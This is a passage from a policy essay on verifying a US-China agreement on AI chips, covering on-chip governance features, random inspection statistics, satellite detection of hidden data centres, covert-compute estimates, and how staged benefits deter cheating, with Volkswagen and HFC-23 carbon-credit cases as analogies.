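If inspectors found a weakness, Beijing could also plausibly claim that it was accidental. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the security technologies built into processors from Intel and its competitor AMD. Those flaws were unintended, but one that Huawei had left in deliberately might look much the same.

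**Joint design review** would let engineers from both countries check, before Huawei manufactured the feature, that it did what the agreement required and had no hidden way to turn it off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a security processor and a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips, concludes that the design would have to be fully open source for all parties to trust it. Huawei might accept that for a small security circuit, but probably not for the whole processor.

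**Shared keys** would stop either country from changing the firmware alone, because the chip would accept an update only if it carried both a Chinese and an American signature. Huawei would have to give up its usual power to sign updates, so the chips would need a way to cancel old keys, which Baker and colleagues say is a common function of cryptographic systems. The United States could then delay a security update by refusing to sign it. China would dislike that, but the chips would keep working on their existing firmware, so China would be less exposed than under an American licence.

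**Independent teardown** would test whether the factory built the design that the engineers reviewed. A laboratory would take finished chips at random, strip them layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. This destroys the chips and can be slow, since a modern chip may have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies to different depths at once, or by examining only the security circuit.

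Experts disagree about how much a teardown can prove. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from August 2026, notes that researchers have sabotaged chips without adding circuits or changing the layout, and that sabotage of this kind is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. It adds that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing work suggesting that closely examining selected areas of a chip may reveal such sabotage. A teardown should at least reveal a missing circuit, but it can't show what firmware the other chips are running.

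### What 300 checks can find

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider it infeasible for people to frequently inspect millions of chips in detail. They suggest that inspectors check all the hardware in a data centre once, then return for random checks, after maintenance, or when something looks suspicious.

Random checks are surprisingly powerful. If a share *q* of the chips lack the feature, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

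1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

because (1 − *q*)^*n* is the chance that every chip drawn is a good one. If 1 percent of declared chips lack the feature, each draw has a 99 percent chance of missing them, and 300 draws in a row have only a 5 percent chance. The inspectors therefore have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% lack the feature | Chance of detection if 0.1% lack it |
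|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

Sampling could keep up with growing Chinese production because the number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of chips. Three hundred checks work about as well on ten million chips as on a hundred thousand. But if the share of chips in violation is one-tenth as large, catching the violation takes ten times as many checks.

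A 26 percent chance of detection may still be enough to deter a violation. It exceeds the 20 percent needed if China's loss would be four times its gain, but not the 50 percent needed if the two are equal. If inspectors checked a fresh sample of 300 chips every month and the violation continued, they would have a 97 percent chance of finding it within a year. If Huawei made 1.5 million chips, 0.1 percent of them would be equivalent to only about 880 H100s, slightly more than the amount at which the American remote-access rule begins to apply.

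All these figures assume that inspectors draw the sample from every declared chip, which is the condition most likely to fail. If China chooses which chips to present, it can present only good ones, and inspectors would find no more with 300,000 checks than with 300. Even honest sampling can miss ungoverned chips if inspectors choose buildings instead of chips. Suppose China has 200 data centres of equal size, and the ungoverned 1 percent of its chips fill two of them. Inspectors who visit ten data centres at random and check 30 chips in each also make 300 checks, but they have only about a 10 percent chance of visiting either of the two with ungoverned chips.

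Inspectors could avoid this by drawing serial numbers from a register made at the packaging plant, then giving China a day or two to show them each chip wherever it was. They would need to see broken chips too. If 3 percent of chips were out of service, about nine of the 300 would be listed as under repair, which is enough to hide a 1 percent violation. Chips under the military exemption would need a separate list of serial numbers, written in advance. Otherwise, China could claim that any ungoverned chip the inspectors had drawn belonged to the military.

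The inspectors would also need to confirm that they had the right chip. A secret key in the chip could identify it, but Harack and colleagues note serious doubts about how secure such keys are. They mention a cheaper method that uses glitter glue and a camera. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so an inspector can photograph the pattern at the factory and check the chip against the photograph months later.

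Even a fair sample depends on checks that work. If checks caught only half of the ungoverned chips they examined, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance of finding a violation affecting 1 percent of chips, instead of 95 percent. If a chip could detect a check and complied only then, the chance would be zero.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran their pollution controls fully only during emissions tests. American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, where the wheels turned on rollers while the car followed a standard driving pattern. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. On the road, the software cut back the pollution controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen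 oxides. Volkswagen began selling these cars in the United States in 2008, and about 11 million vehicles worldwide eventually had the software.

Researchers exposed the fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show that diesel cars could run cleanly under strict American rules. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, including one on a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed when the California regulator tested them on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the driving conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

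The engineers published their findings in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit the cheating until September 2015. In between, it blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. The delay ended because regulators threatened to withhold approval from the company's 2016 models and because an employee told Californian officials the truth in August 2015, against his superiors' instructions.

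For an AI chip, a test at the factory gate is like the test on rollers. The equivalent of a road test would measure the chip while it did its normal work in its usual data centre, at a time the operator could not predict and with equipment the chip's maker did not control. Suppose inspectors draw a serial number and the chip's attestation records show three weeks of light use. If a separate meter shows that its server drew close to full power throughout, the two records can't both be right. Comparing the server with similar ones doing similar work would help to rule out an innocent explanation, as the comparison with the BMW did.

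Inspectors would find this harder than the engineers in West Virginia did, because anyone could rent or borrow a Volkswagen. Foreigners could buy exported Ascend servers and test them without telling Huawei, but they could test chips in Chinese data centres only on terms that Beijing had accepted.

### Checks that don't depend on the feature

The power meter in that example works even if the governance feature is missing. Baker and colleagues build a system on this principle, with six largely independent layers of checking. One layer is the security feature inside the chip. Two use devices separate from the chip. One of these uses network taps that copy some of the data passing between machines, and the other uses sensors that measure things like electricity use. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

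Separate devices would make Huawei's control of the chip much less important, because the inspecting side could buy them from suppliers it trusted. It could also attach them to chips made before the agreement. But the devices are less precise because they have to infer what a chip is doing from the outside. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend them mainly where a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much. Meters would probably detect a hall full of ungoverned chips running at full power, but they could miss a few dozen.

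China would worry that an American network tap was also a spying device. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* offers the most detailed answer. The tap would turn the traffic into short digital fingerprints, called hashes, and send out only those. China would keep the original data. Inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and China would have to put the matching data into a sealed computer room inside its own data centre. It couldn't substitute other data, because the hashes wouldn't match. Computers trusted by each side would then rerun the work and release only an agreed result, such as whether the job broke a rule.

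To stop the tap from sending anything else, a glass splitter would copy its output to China, which could calculate the same hashes and compare them. A splitter is just fused optical fibre, so both countries could examine it under a microscope and would not have to trust each other's chips.

Using several layers raises the chance of detection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the chip's attestations, the network taps and the staff interviews each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation. If they are independent, their combined chance is 66 percent, enough to pass a 50 percent threshold that none of them reaches alone. But if all three cover only the data centres on a list that China wrote, none of them will expose a violation at a data centre missing from the list.

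The layers that rely on people may be weaker in China than they were at Volkswagen. The Volkswagen employee risked his career, but a Huawei engineer who told an American inspector about a military order could go to prison. Baker and colleagues note that governments could start using whistleblowing and interviews quickly because they need little new technology. Harack and colleagues expect them to have severe limitations when the stakes are high, because a state can give the work to loyal people and keep inspectors away from everyone else.

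More layers also mean more false alarms. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. The August 2026 draft proposes testing the system to learn what its ordinary errors look like, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate the rest. One reader replied that a cheat could keep its violations as rare as those ordinary errors and wait for inspectors to start ignoring them. The draft leaves this problem largely unsolved. Its author also agrees with another reader that the system doesn't help if China can build data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

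### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware in April 2026 and rated each by how close it was to use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that need research are plausible but have no working prototype. The table gives the ratings most relevant to the bargain.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now |
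| Power monitoring | Usable now to find large computing sites, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Register of chips | Near-term |
| Location check | Near-term in software, needs research if the hardware must resist tampering |
| Attestation | Near-term with commercial technology, needs research if it must resist a state |
| Metering of computation on the chip | Needs research |
| Licence that can disable a chip | Needs research |
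| Limit on connections between chips, built into the chip | Speculative |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most tend to be the least mature. The maturity ratings are Ansari's own judgements based on published work, so they could miss progress inside companies or intelligence agencies. But Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, warning that people could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers without substantial further research.

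Ansari estimates a total delay of six to eight years or more for the most critical mechanisms. About half of that is the time new chips would take to replace old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives shorter estimates of one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips, and two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time needed to replace enough of the old ones.

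China would probably be slow to replace its old chips because it is short of new ones, which is a good reason to start with devices that fit existing servers. The August 2026 draft proposes a system intended for governments to install within months, using mostly parts already on sale, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet built the whole system or tested it against a state's hackers. One essential part, a filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic, exists only in a reprogrammable version that may not be secure enough for a treaty.

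An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors, serial numbers and electricity meters. If Huawei started work on stronger attestation at once and took the 18 months to four years that Ansari cites for leading chip companies, its first suitable chips would appear between 2028 and 2031.

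## Finding the data centres that run ungoverned chips

Serial numbers and electricity meters help only in data centres that inspectors know about. China could keep its ungoverned chips elsewhere, but to use them it would need electricity, cooling and network connections. Inspectors could look for these, which gives them a second chance to find chips they missed at the factory.

Heat is especially hard to hide. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, so it needs equipment that can remove heat at the same rate.

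### How many chips are there to find?

Before they started searching, inspectors would want to know how many chips were missing. They could compare the stock China declared at the start of the bargain with outside estimates, but those estimates are very rough. ChinaTalk's April 2026 central estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
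|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The rented chips are outside China, so about 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside it. Suppose this figure is exactly right and China declares 1.5 million. The undeclared 300,000 would fill thirty 10 MW sites. The declaration would still look reasonable, because the uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is several times larger than the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher central estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, and an even wider range.

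ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and it came to nearly the same total. That makes the central figure more believable, but ChinaTalk is still confident only that it is right within an order of magnitude. The supply count also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, so China could honestly declare fewer chips than outsiders had counted.

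An official Chinese total can be hard to interpret. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to a government speech claiming that China's AI computing power had reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. An H100 performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers, so the total could equal about 1.6 million H100s or 800,000, depending on which format the speech used. A list of individual chips would avoid this problem, and inspectors could check every chip on it, but this wouldn't reveal any chips China had left off.

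### What satellites can recognise

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, examine how large a site must be before outsiders can find it. Their answer depends largely on what the cooling equipment looks like from above.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
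| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Many commercial buildings |

A row of cooling towers beside a 10 MW data centre stands out because the site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A site of 100 H100-equivalents, however, fits inside a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

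Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The 10,000 figure rests on one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that uses satellite images to classify buildings as data centres or not. The program identified every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites the sample contained.

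Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also have better images and methods than open researchers. But judging a picture of one building is easier than searching a country. If China had 100,000 buildings of a suitable size and the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings.

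Data centres may be hard to find even in the United States, where permits and company filings are much easier to access than in China. Epoch AI maps American data centres using satellite images and public records, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some are too obscure to find. Epoch AI thinks sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. That threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's program worked.

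Satellite images also don't show whether a data centre is full of AI chips or ordinary servers. China might therefore find it easiest to hide ungoverned chips in a hall of an ordinary data centre. The agreement could require China to list every data centre above, say, 5 MW, whatever it contained, and to let inspectors visit any of them. An unlisted data centre above that size would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what was inside.

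Paperwork can reveal sites that satellites would miss. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, describes projects that Bloomberg found partly through permit documents. The companies had named the banned chips they planned to use in those documents, and the sites would have averaged about 3,000 chips each. Government statements also disclosed a working site in Xinjiang with the computing power of around 12,000 H100s. However, these operators were not hiding, and a secret state programme would presumably not file such documents.

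### When China tries to hide a site

Koopmanschap and Barten think that if China actively concealed its data centres, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, and they stress that the whole range is very uncertain.

A steady 10 MW load in electricity records would not by itself identify a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. Inspectors would need Chinese utilities to hand over the records, and a hidden site could generate its own power or share a factory's supply. Adding a 10 MW hall of AI chips to a smelter that used 300 MW would raise the site's total consumption by only about 3 percent, and a few more cooling units would attract little attention.

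Aircraft can photograph a building more closely than satellites can, but China could refuse them permission to fly. Intercepting network traffic would not help much either, because chips exchange most of their training data inside the building and the operator could disconnect the site from outside networks.

An underground data centre would be hidden from cameras, but its fans and compressors would still make the ground vibrate. Sensors can detect these vibrations only from nearby, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a province. Good dampers might also absorb the vibrations.

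Large secret sites also risk exposure because they need many electricians, engineers and guards, any of whom might talk. Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave less paperwork.

Ownership records give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. That is still ten times the number in the largest site they think China might plausibly conceal. Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of the chips.

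### The claim that 98.5 percent could be found

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, relies on an estimate that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

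The 98.5 percent is a share of the world's chips. The Astral Codex Ten post later applies it to China alone, saying the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of Chinese chips under inspection. That doesn't follow, because all the missing chips could be in China. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents today, so the missing 1.5 percent would be 300,000. If China had all of them, it would be hiding about a sixth of the computing power inside its borders.

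The group's supplement on covert projects, which readers quoted in the discussion under a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), also gives its estimate as a share of the world's AI computing power. The group estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of that total without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

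The median estimate of what China could hide is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States later finds them. The scenario itself assumes a smaller covert project of about 500,000, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by the start of 2029. Neither figure applies to today, when 1.5 million would be more than four-fifths of the total in China.

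The estimate assumes that the US government carries out the whole plan competently and that China has only a year to prepare. China might have much longer, because it would be one of the negotiators. Customer records also have gaps where inspectors would most need them. Nvidia's records would not show where smugglers took a chip, and TSMC's would not cover chips that SMIC made. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

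The estimate could also understate the chance of detection. The group thinks the United States would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without new technology. It is more confident about 2040, by which time its scenario includes reliable lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing secrets. One reader doubted that China or the United States would attempt such a project if both were frightened enough of AI to sign the deal. Another replied that each could still gain power by cheating, so a government that feared AI might support a stricter limit and then break it.

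### How much would a hidden stock matter?

In the Plan A scenario, about half the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research. The declared projects therefore have around 200 times as much computing power for research as a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group calculates a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

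The same 500,000 H100-equivalents would matter far more today, because they would make up about 2.5 percent of the world's total computing power and more than a quarter of the computing power inside China. Epoch AI says 660,000 H100-equivalents was comparable to what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. A covert project with 500,000 would have had about three-quarters as much.

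A hidden site's share of the total does not determine everything it can do. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10^24, another at 10^25, and two at 10^27. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, *N* of them need

*T*/(*N* × 4 × 10^14)

seconds to complete a training run of *T* operations.

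| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

A site barely large enough for satellites to detect could exceed the strictest training limit in three days but would need eight years to exceed the loosest. An agreement on chip features might not limit training at all, though, and China might want the site for codebreaking or for running a finished model in its military. Even 1,000 H100-equivalents could be useful for either purpose. Inspectors have little chance of reliably finding sites that small, which is another argument for a military exemption that would make hiding them unnecessary.

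Plan A deals with the hidden stock of chips partly by letting the declared stock grow. Its supporters expect a covert project to get new algorithms but not new chips, so the project's share of the world's computing power will shrink. The plan therefore expands computing power while trying to slow the development of better algorithms.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this builds up computing power, which could later fuel an intelligence explosion. By the 2030s, many companies and countries would have enough chips and good enough software to start one. Forethought thinks a single project that secretly started one could have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a week.

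This is compatible with the estimate of more than a decade if the project can also use chips that are not hidden. China could use the hidden chips to develop a better AI, then run it in the much larger data centres it had declared. Inspectors there would have to notice the change and stop it within days.

Limiting everyone's chips would leave less computing power for such a project to seize. But it would also make hidden chips more valuable, since 100,000 of them would be a larger share of the world total. A government choosing between the two approaches has to judge whether it is more worried about hidden chips or about losing control of known ones.

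### Better algorithms and smaller sites

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If the requirement halves every year, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today would take about 3,000 in five years. A site of that size could avoid detection by satellite without much concealment.

The declared projects would benefit from the same algorithms, so the hidden one might not catch up. But a model that can help someone design a biological weapon is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements between governments that don't trust each other become impossible once a few scattered supercomputers can train dangerous AI.

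Plan A would also make AI research public, which could help a covert project. In one scenario, researchers find a promising route to continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while it works. *AI 2040* calls this "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that somebody might publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, claiming that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, a small hidden site could copy published discoveries but would have trouble using many of them. However, the 90 percent is only that reader's figure, and a single discovery that needs little computing power could be enough to upset the agreement.

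More efficient chips also let a hidden site do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and about 23,000 by then. Chinese chips will probably improve more slowly, but a satellite detection limit stated in megawatts will still allow more hidden computing power each year.

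China could also spread its chips over many small sites. It could divide 100,000 H100-equivalents among fifty buildings, with 2,000 in each building drawing about 2 MW. Training one model across fifty buildings used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the results. This loses some efficiency but needs much less communication. Running copies of a finished model needs even less communication, because each site can work alone.

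Using fifty sites also creates more opportunities for a leak. If each site has an independent 2 percent chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 64 percent. If tighter secrecy cuts the chance per site to 0.2 percent, the overall chance falls to about 10 percent. Discovering one site would reveal only 2,000 H100-equivalents, but it would prove a violation, and the site's suppliers and network connections might lead inspectors to the others.

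Even if nobody found the sites, the ungoverned chips would not last indefinitely. Most AI chips under heavy use may fail after about five years, and newer chips would make them less valuable before then. China could keep a large covert project going for a decade only if it had a hidden supply of replacements.

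## Benefits that make cheating unprofitable

Inspectors have little chance of finding a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, so better monitoring can raise the probability of detection, *p*, only to a limited degree. The way Washington delivers the benefits can also change *V*, what China gains from successful cheating, and *L*, what China loses if inspectors catch it in time. Cheating is unprofitable when *p* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *L*), so well-structured benefits lower *V*, raise *L* or make violations easier to see.

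| Structure | Effect on *V* | Effect on *L* | Effect on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment up front | Rises at once if the goods help China make chips | Low from the first day | None |
| Payment in stages | Rises gradually, if at all | High at first, lower after each payment | Rises if each payment requires an inspection |
| Reward per chip | Little change | Small, because China loses only the reward for the hidden chips | Rises only for chips that China submits |
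| Reward for the whole output | Little change | Large, because one violation puts everything at stake | Rises if China must account for every chip |
| Durable goods, such as tools and designs | Rises and stays high | Low after delivery | Rises if foreign engineers service the machines |
| Continuing supplies, such as memory and parts | Rises if China can divert them | High until China can replace them | Rises if inspectors can match deliveries to chips |
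| Deposit | None | Higher until the refund | None |
| Reward for disclosure | Falls, because China has less to hide | Little change | Rises |
| Assets the other side can disable or reach | May rise, because China hedges | Potentially very high | Little change |

### The last payment

Suppose that successful cheating is worth 10 to China and that Washington would respond to a violation with new restrictions that take 10 away from China. If Washington has also promised benefits worth 30 but delivered none of them, China would lose 40 if caught, so cheating is unprofitable when the chance of detection is above 20 percent. If Washington instead delivers all of the same benefits on the day of signing, China would lose only 10, and the chance of detection would have to be above 50 percent to make cheating unprofitable.

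Paying in three instalments of 10 starts well but gets weaker.

| Benefits still unpaid | *L* | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 20% |
| 20 | 30 | 25% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 0 | 10 | 50% |

An inspection regime with a 30 percent chance of catching a violation would deter cheating until the second payment but not after it. China could sign in good faith, comply for two years and then notice that it had little left to lose by cheating.

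Another advantage of instalments is that withholding one is much easier than punishing a violation. If the next delivery depends on a completed inspection and China turns the inspectors away, the United States can withhold the delivery without having to prove anything.

Continuing the payments indefinitely avoids a scheduled last payment. Suppose the benefit is worth 6 a year and the agreement has a one-in-five chance each year of collapsing for some unrelated reason. In any year the agreement is still in force, China can expect an average of five payments, including the one due now, worth 30 in total, so the threshold stays at 20 percent.

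But if the chance of collapse is one in two, China can expect only two payments, so *L* falls to 22 and the threshold rises to 31 percent. Cheating therefore becomes more attractive when the American government looks likely to abandon the deal, even if it never does.

China would also worry that Washington would accept its concessions and then withhold the later benefits. The two governments could reduce that risk by staging the obligations too, so that each shipment comes after China fits the features in another group of data centres. Neither side would then have carried out much more of the deal than the other at any point.

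### Tools, memory and rented chips

Some benefits would help China cheat. A lithography scanner delivered under the bargain could print undeclared chips, even after Washington cancelled the rest of the deal. If such a benefit doubled *V* from 10 to 20 while *L* stayed at 40, the threshold would rise from 20 to 33 percent. After the last payment, it would be 67 percent. Chip designs are worse still, because Washington cannot take back a file that Chinese engineers have copied.

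A servicing contract makes a durable good, such as an ASML scanner, partly a continuing supply, because China would lose some of the scanner's value if ASML's engineers stopped coming. The loss would be slow, though, because a fab with several scanners could strip one for parts to keep the others working.

Memory runs out faster, and a packaging plant that gets no more HBM has to stop making most kinds of AI chip once it has used up its stock. But the same stacks would work equally well in ungoverned chips, and HBM is the input that Huawei's hidden production would most need. To deal with this, suppliers could deliver only to packaging plants that inspectors watch, and send each shipment only after the previous one has turned up in registered chips or counted rejects. This would raise *p* as well as *L*.

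HBM would still provide less leverage over China as Chinese memory makers improved. If Chinese-made HBM cut the value of future deliveries from 30 to 10, *L* would be 20 and the threshold would be 33 percent, the same as after two of the three instalments. The most advanced scanners would stay scarce for longer, but Washington would be least willing to supply them, so there may be no ideal good to offer.

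Permission to rent chips abroad comes fairly close to a benefit that would make cheating unprofitable. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies were renting roughly a million H100-equivalents outside China, a practice the American remote-access rule of November 2026 now restricts. Relaxing the rule would give China computing power that Washington could cut off within a day, without putting hardware in China that could be moved to a hidden site. But Chinese companies could still train a model abroad and bring it home. Beijing might also value the offer less than Chinese companies do, since it wants a domestic chip industry and doesn't want to depend on foreign data centres.

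### A reward for each chip

Rewarding China for each governed chip sounds fair and would be easy to administer. China would submit chips with working governance features and receive memory or money in proportion. If it hid 10 percent of its output, it would lose 10 percent of the reward.

That loss is too small to deter much. With a total reward of 30, hiding a tenth of the chips puts only 3 at stake. Adding the response, worth 10, brings *L* to 13 and the threshold to 43 percent. If the whole reward depends on the whole output, the same violation puts all 30 at stake, which raises *L* to 40 and lowers the threshold to 20 percent.

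China would also choose which chips to leave out. It would submit those that run shopping sites and office software, where the feature would barely hinder it, and withhold those it wanted for codebreaking or a secret training run. Washington would be paying for features on the chips it worried about least. Depending on the agreement's wording, this might not even be a violation, because China would just be declining some of the money.

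The all-or-nothing condition also has weaknesses. Once China has hidden one chip, it risks nothing more by hiding another thousand. China could also lose all the benefits because of one company's mistake, and Washington might be reluctant to withdraw them all over a few missing servers. If Washington responded only half the time, the threshold would double to 40 percent, only slightly better than the 43 percent for a per-chip reward with a reliable response.

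A steep scale would avoid some of this. The agreement could ignore a discrepancy of 0.1 percent, suspend a quarter of the benefits at 1 percent and suspend all of them at 5 percent. A government could then make small errors without losing most of its benefits, and one that had already hidden a few chips would still have a reason to stop. The exact steps would matter less than making the loss grow much faster than the number of hidden chips.

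### The carbon credits that paid for more gas

A scheme that paid factories, many of them Chinese, for each unit of emissions they avoided has gone wrong before. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn a carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Companies and governments in rich countries bought the credits to meet their own targets. One of these other gases was HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet about as much as 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

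At a typical plant, making a kilogram of refrigerant also produced about 30 grams of waste HFC-23, which counted as 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, destroying that waste earned €3.51 and cost about 9 cents, while the refrigerant itself sold for around €1.60. A factory could earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product, so it had a reason to make refrigerant even when there was no demand for it.

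Nineteen plants signed up, nearly the whole industry in the developing world. Michael Wara, an American legal scholar who studied the market, complained that the credits were funnelling rich countries' money into one industry, according to Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007). Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) put HFC-23's share at one-third of all credits the scheme had issued since 2006. Capturing all of the developing world's HFC-23 would have cost about $31 million a year, but rich countries were on course to pay hundreds of millions of euros for it.

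The scheme's board saw the danger and limited credits to existing plants with at least three years of production records from 2000 to 2004. It also capped the by-product a plant could claim at 3 percent of its refrigerant output. The plants reported an average of 2.99 percent. DuPont had cut its own figure to 1.3 percent because by-product wastes energy and raw materials, but a plant that earned credits had little reason to do the same.

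Production at the participating plants also grew by about 50 percent in the years used to set their allowance, while analysts had expected 33 percent. Demand for refrigerant might explain the difference, so this is only circumstantial evidence of gaming. Under the limit on new plants, any factory built later got no credits and could release its HFC-23 into the air. Beijing taxed the credits at 65 percent and had raised or expected more than $2 billion, which gave it a stake in the scheme and little reason to order the factories to destroy the gas without payment.

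*Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements of HFC-23 at five remote stations from Ireland to Tasmania. Global emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, and until 2012 the measurements agreed with what factories and governments reported. So while the credits lasted, the factories were destroying the gas they claimed to destroy. An outside auditor had to certify the destruction before they were paid.

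The credits stopped, and reported destruction under the scheme fell to zero by the end of 2014. Emissions climbed to 14,500 tonnes that year. Stanley and colleagues think some plants switched off equipment they already owned. The equipment was cheap to run, but nobody was paying for it any more. India let its producers release the gas freely until October 2016.

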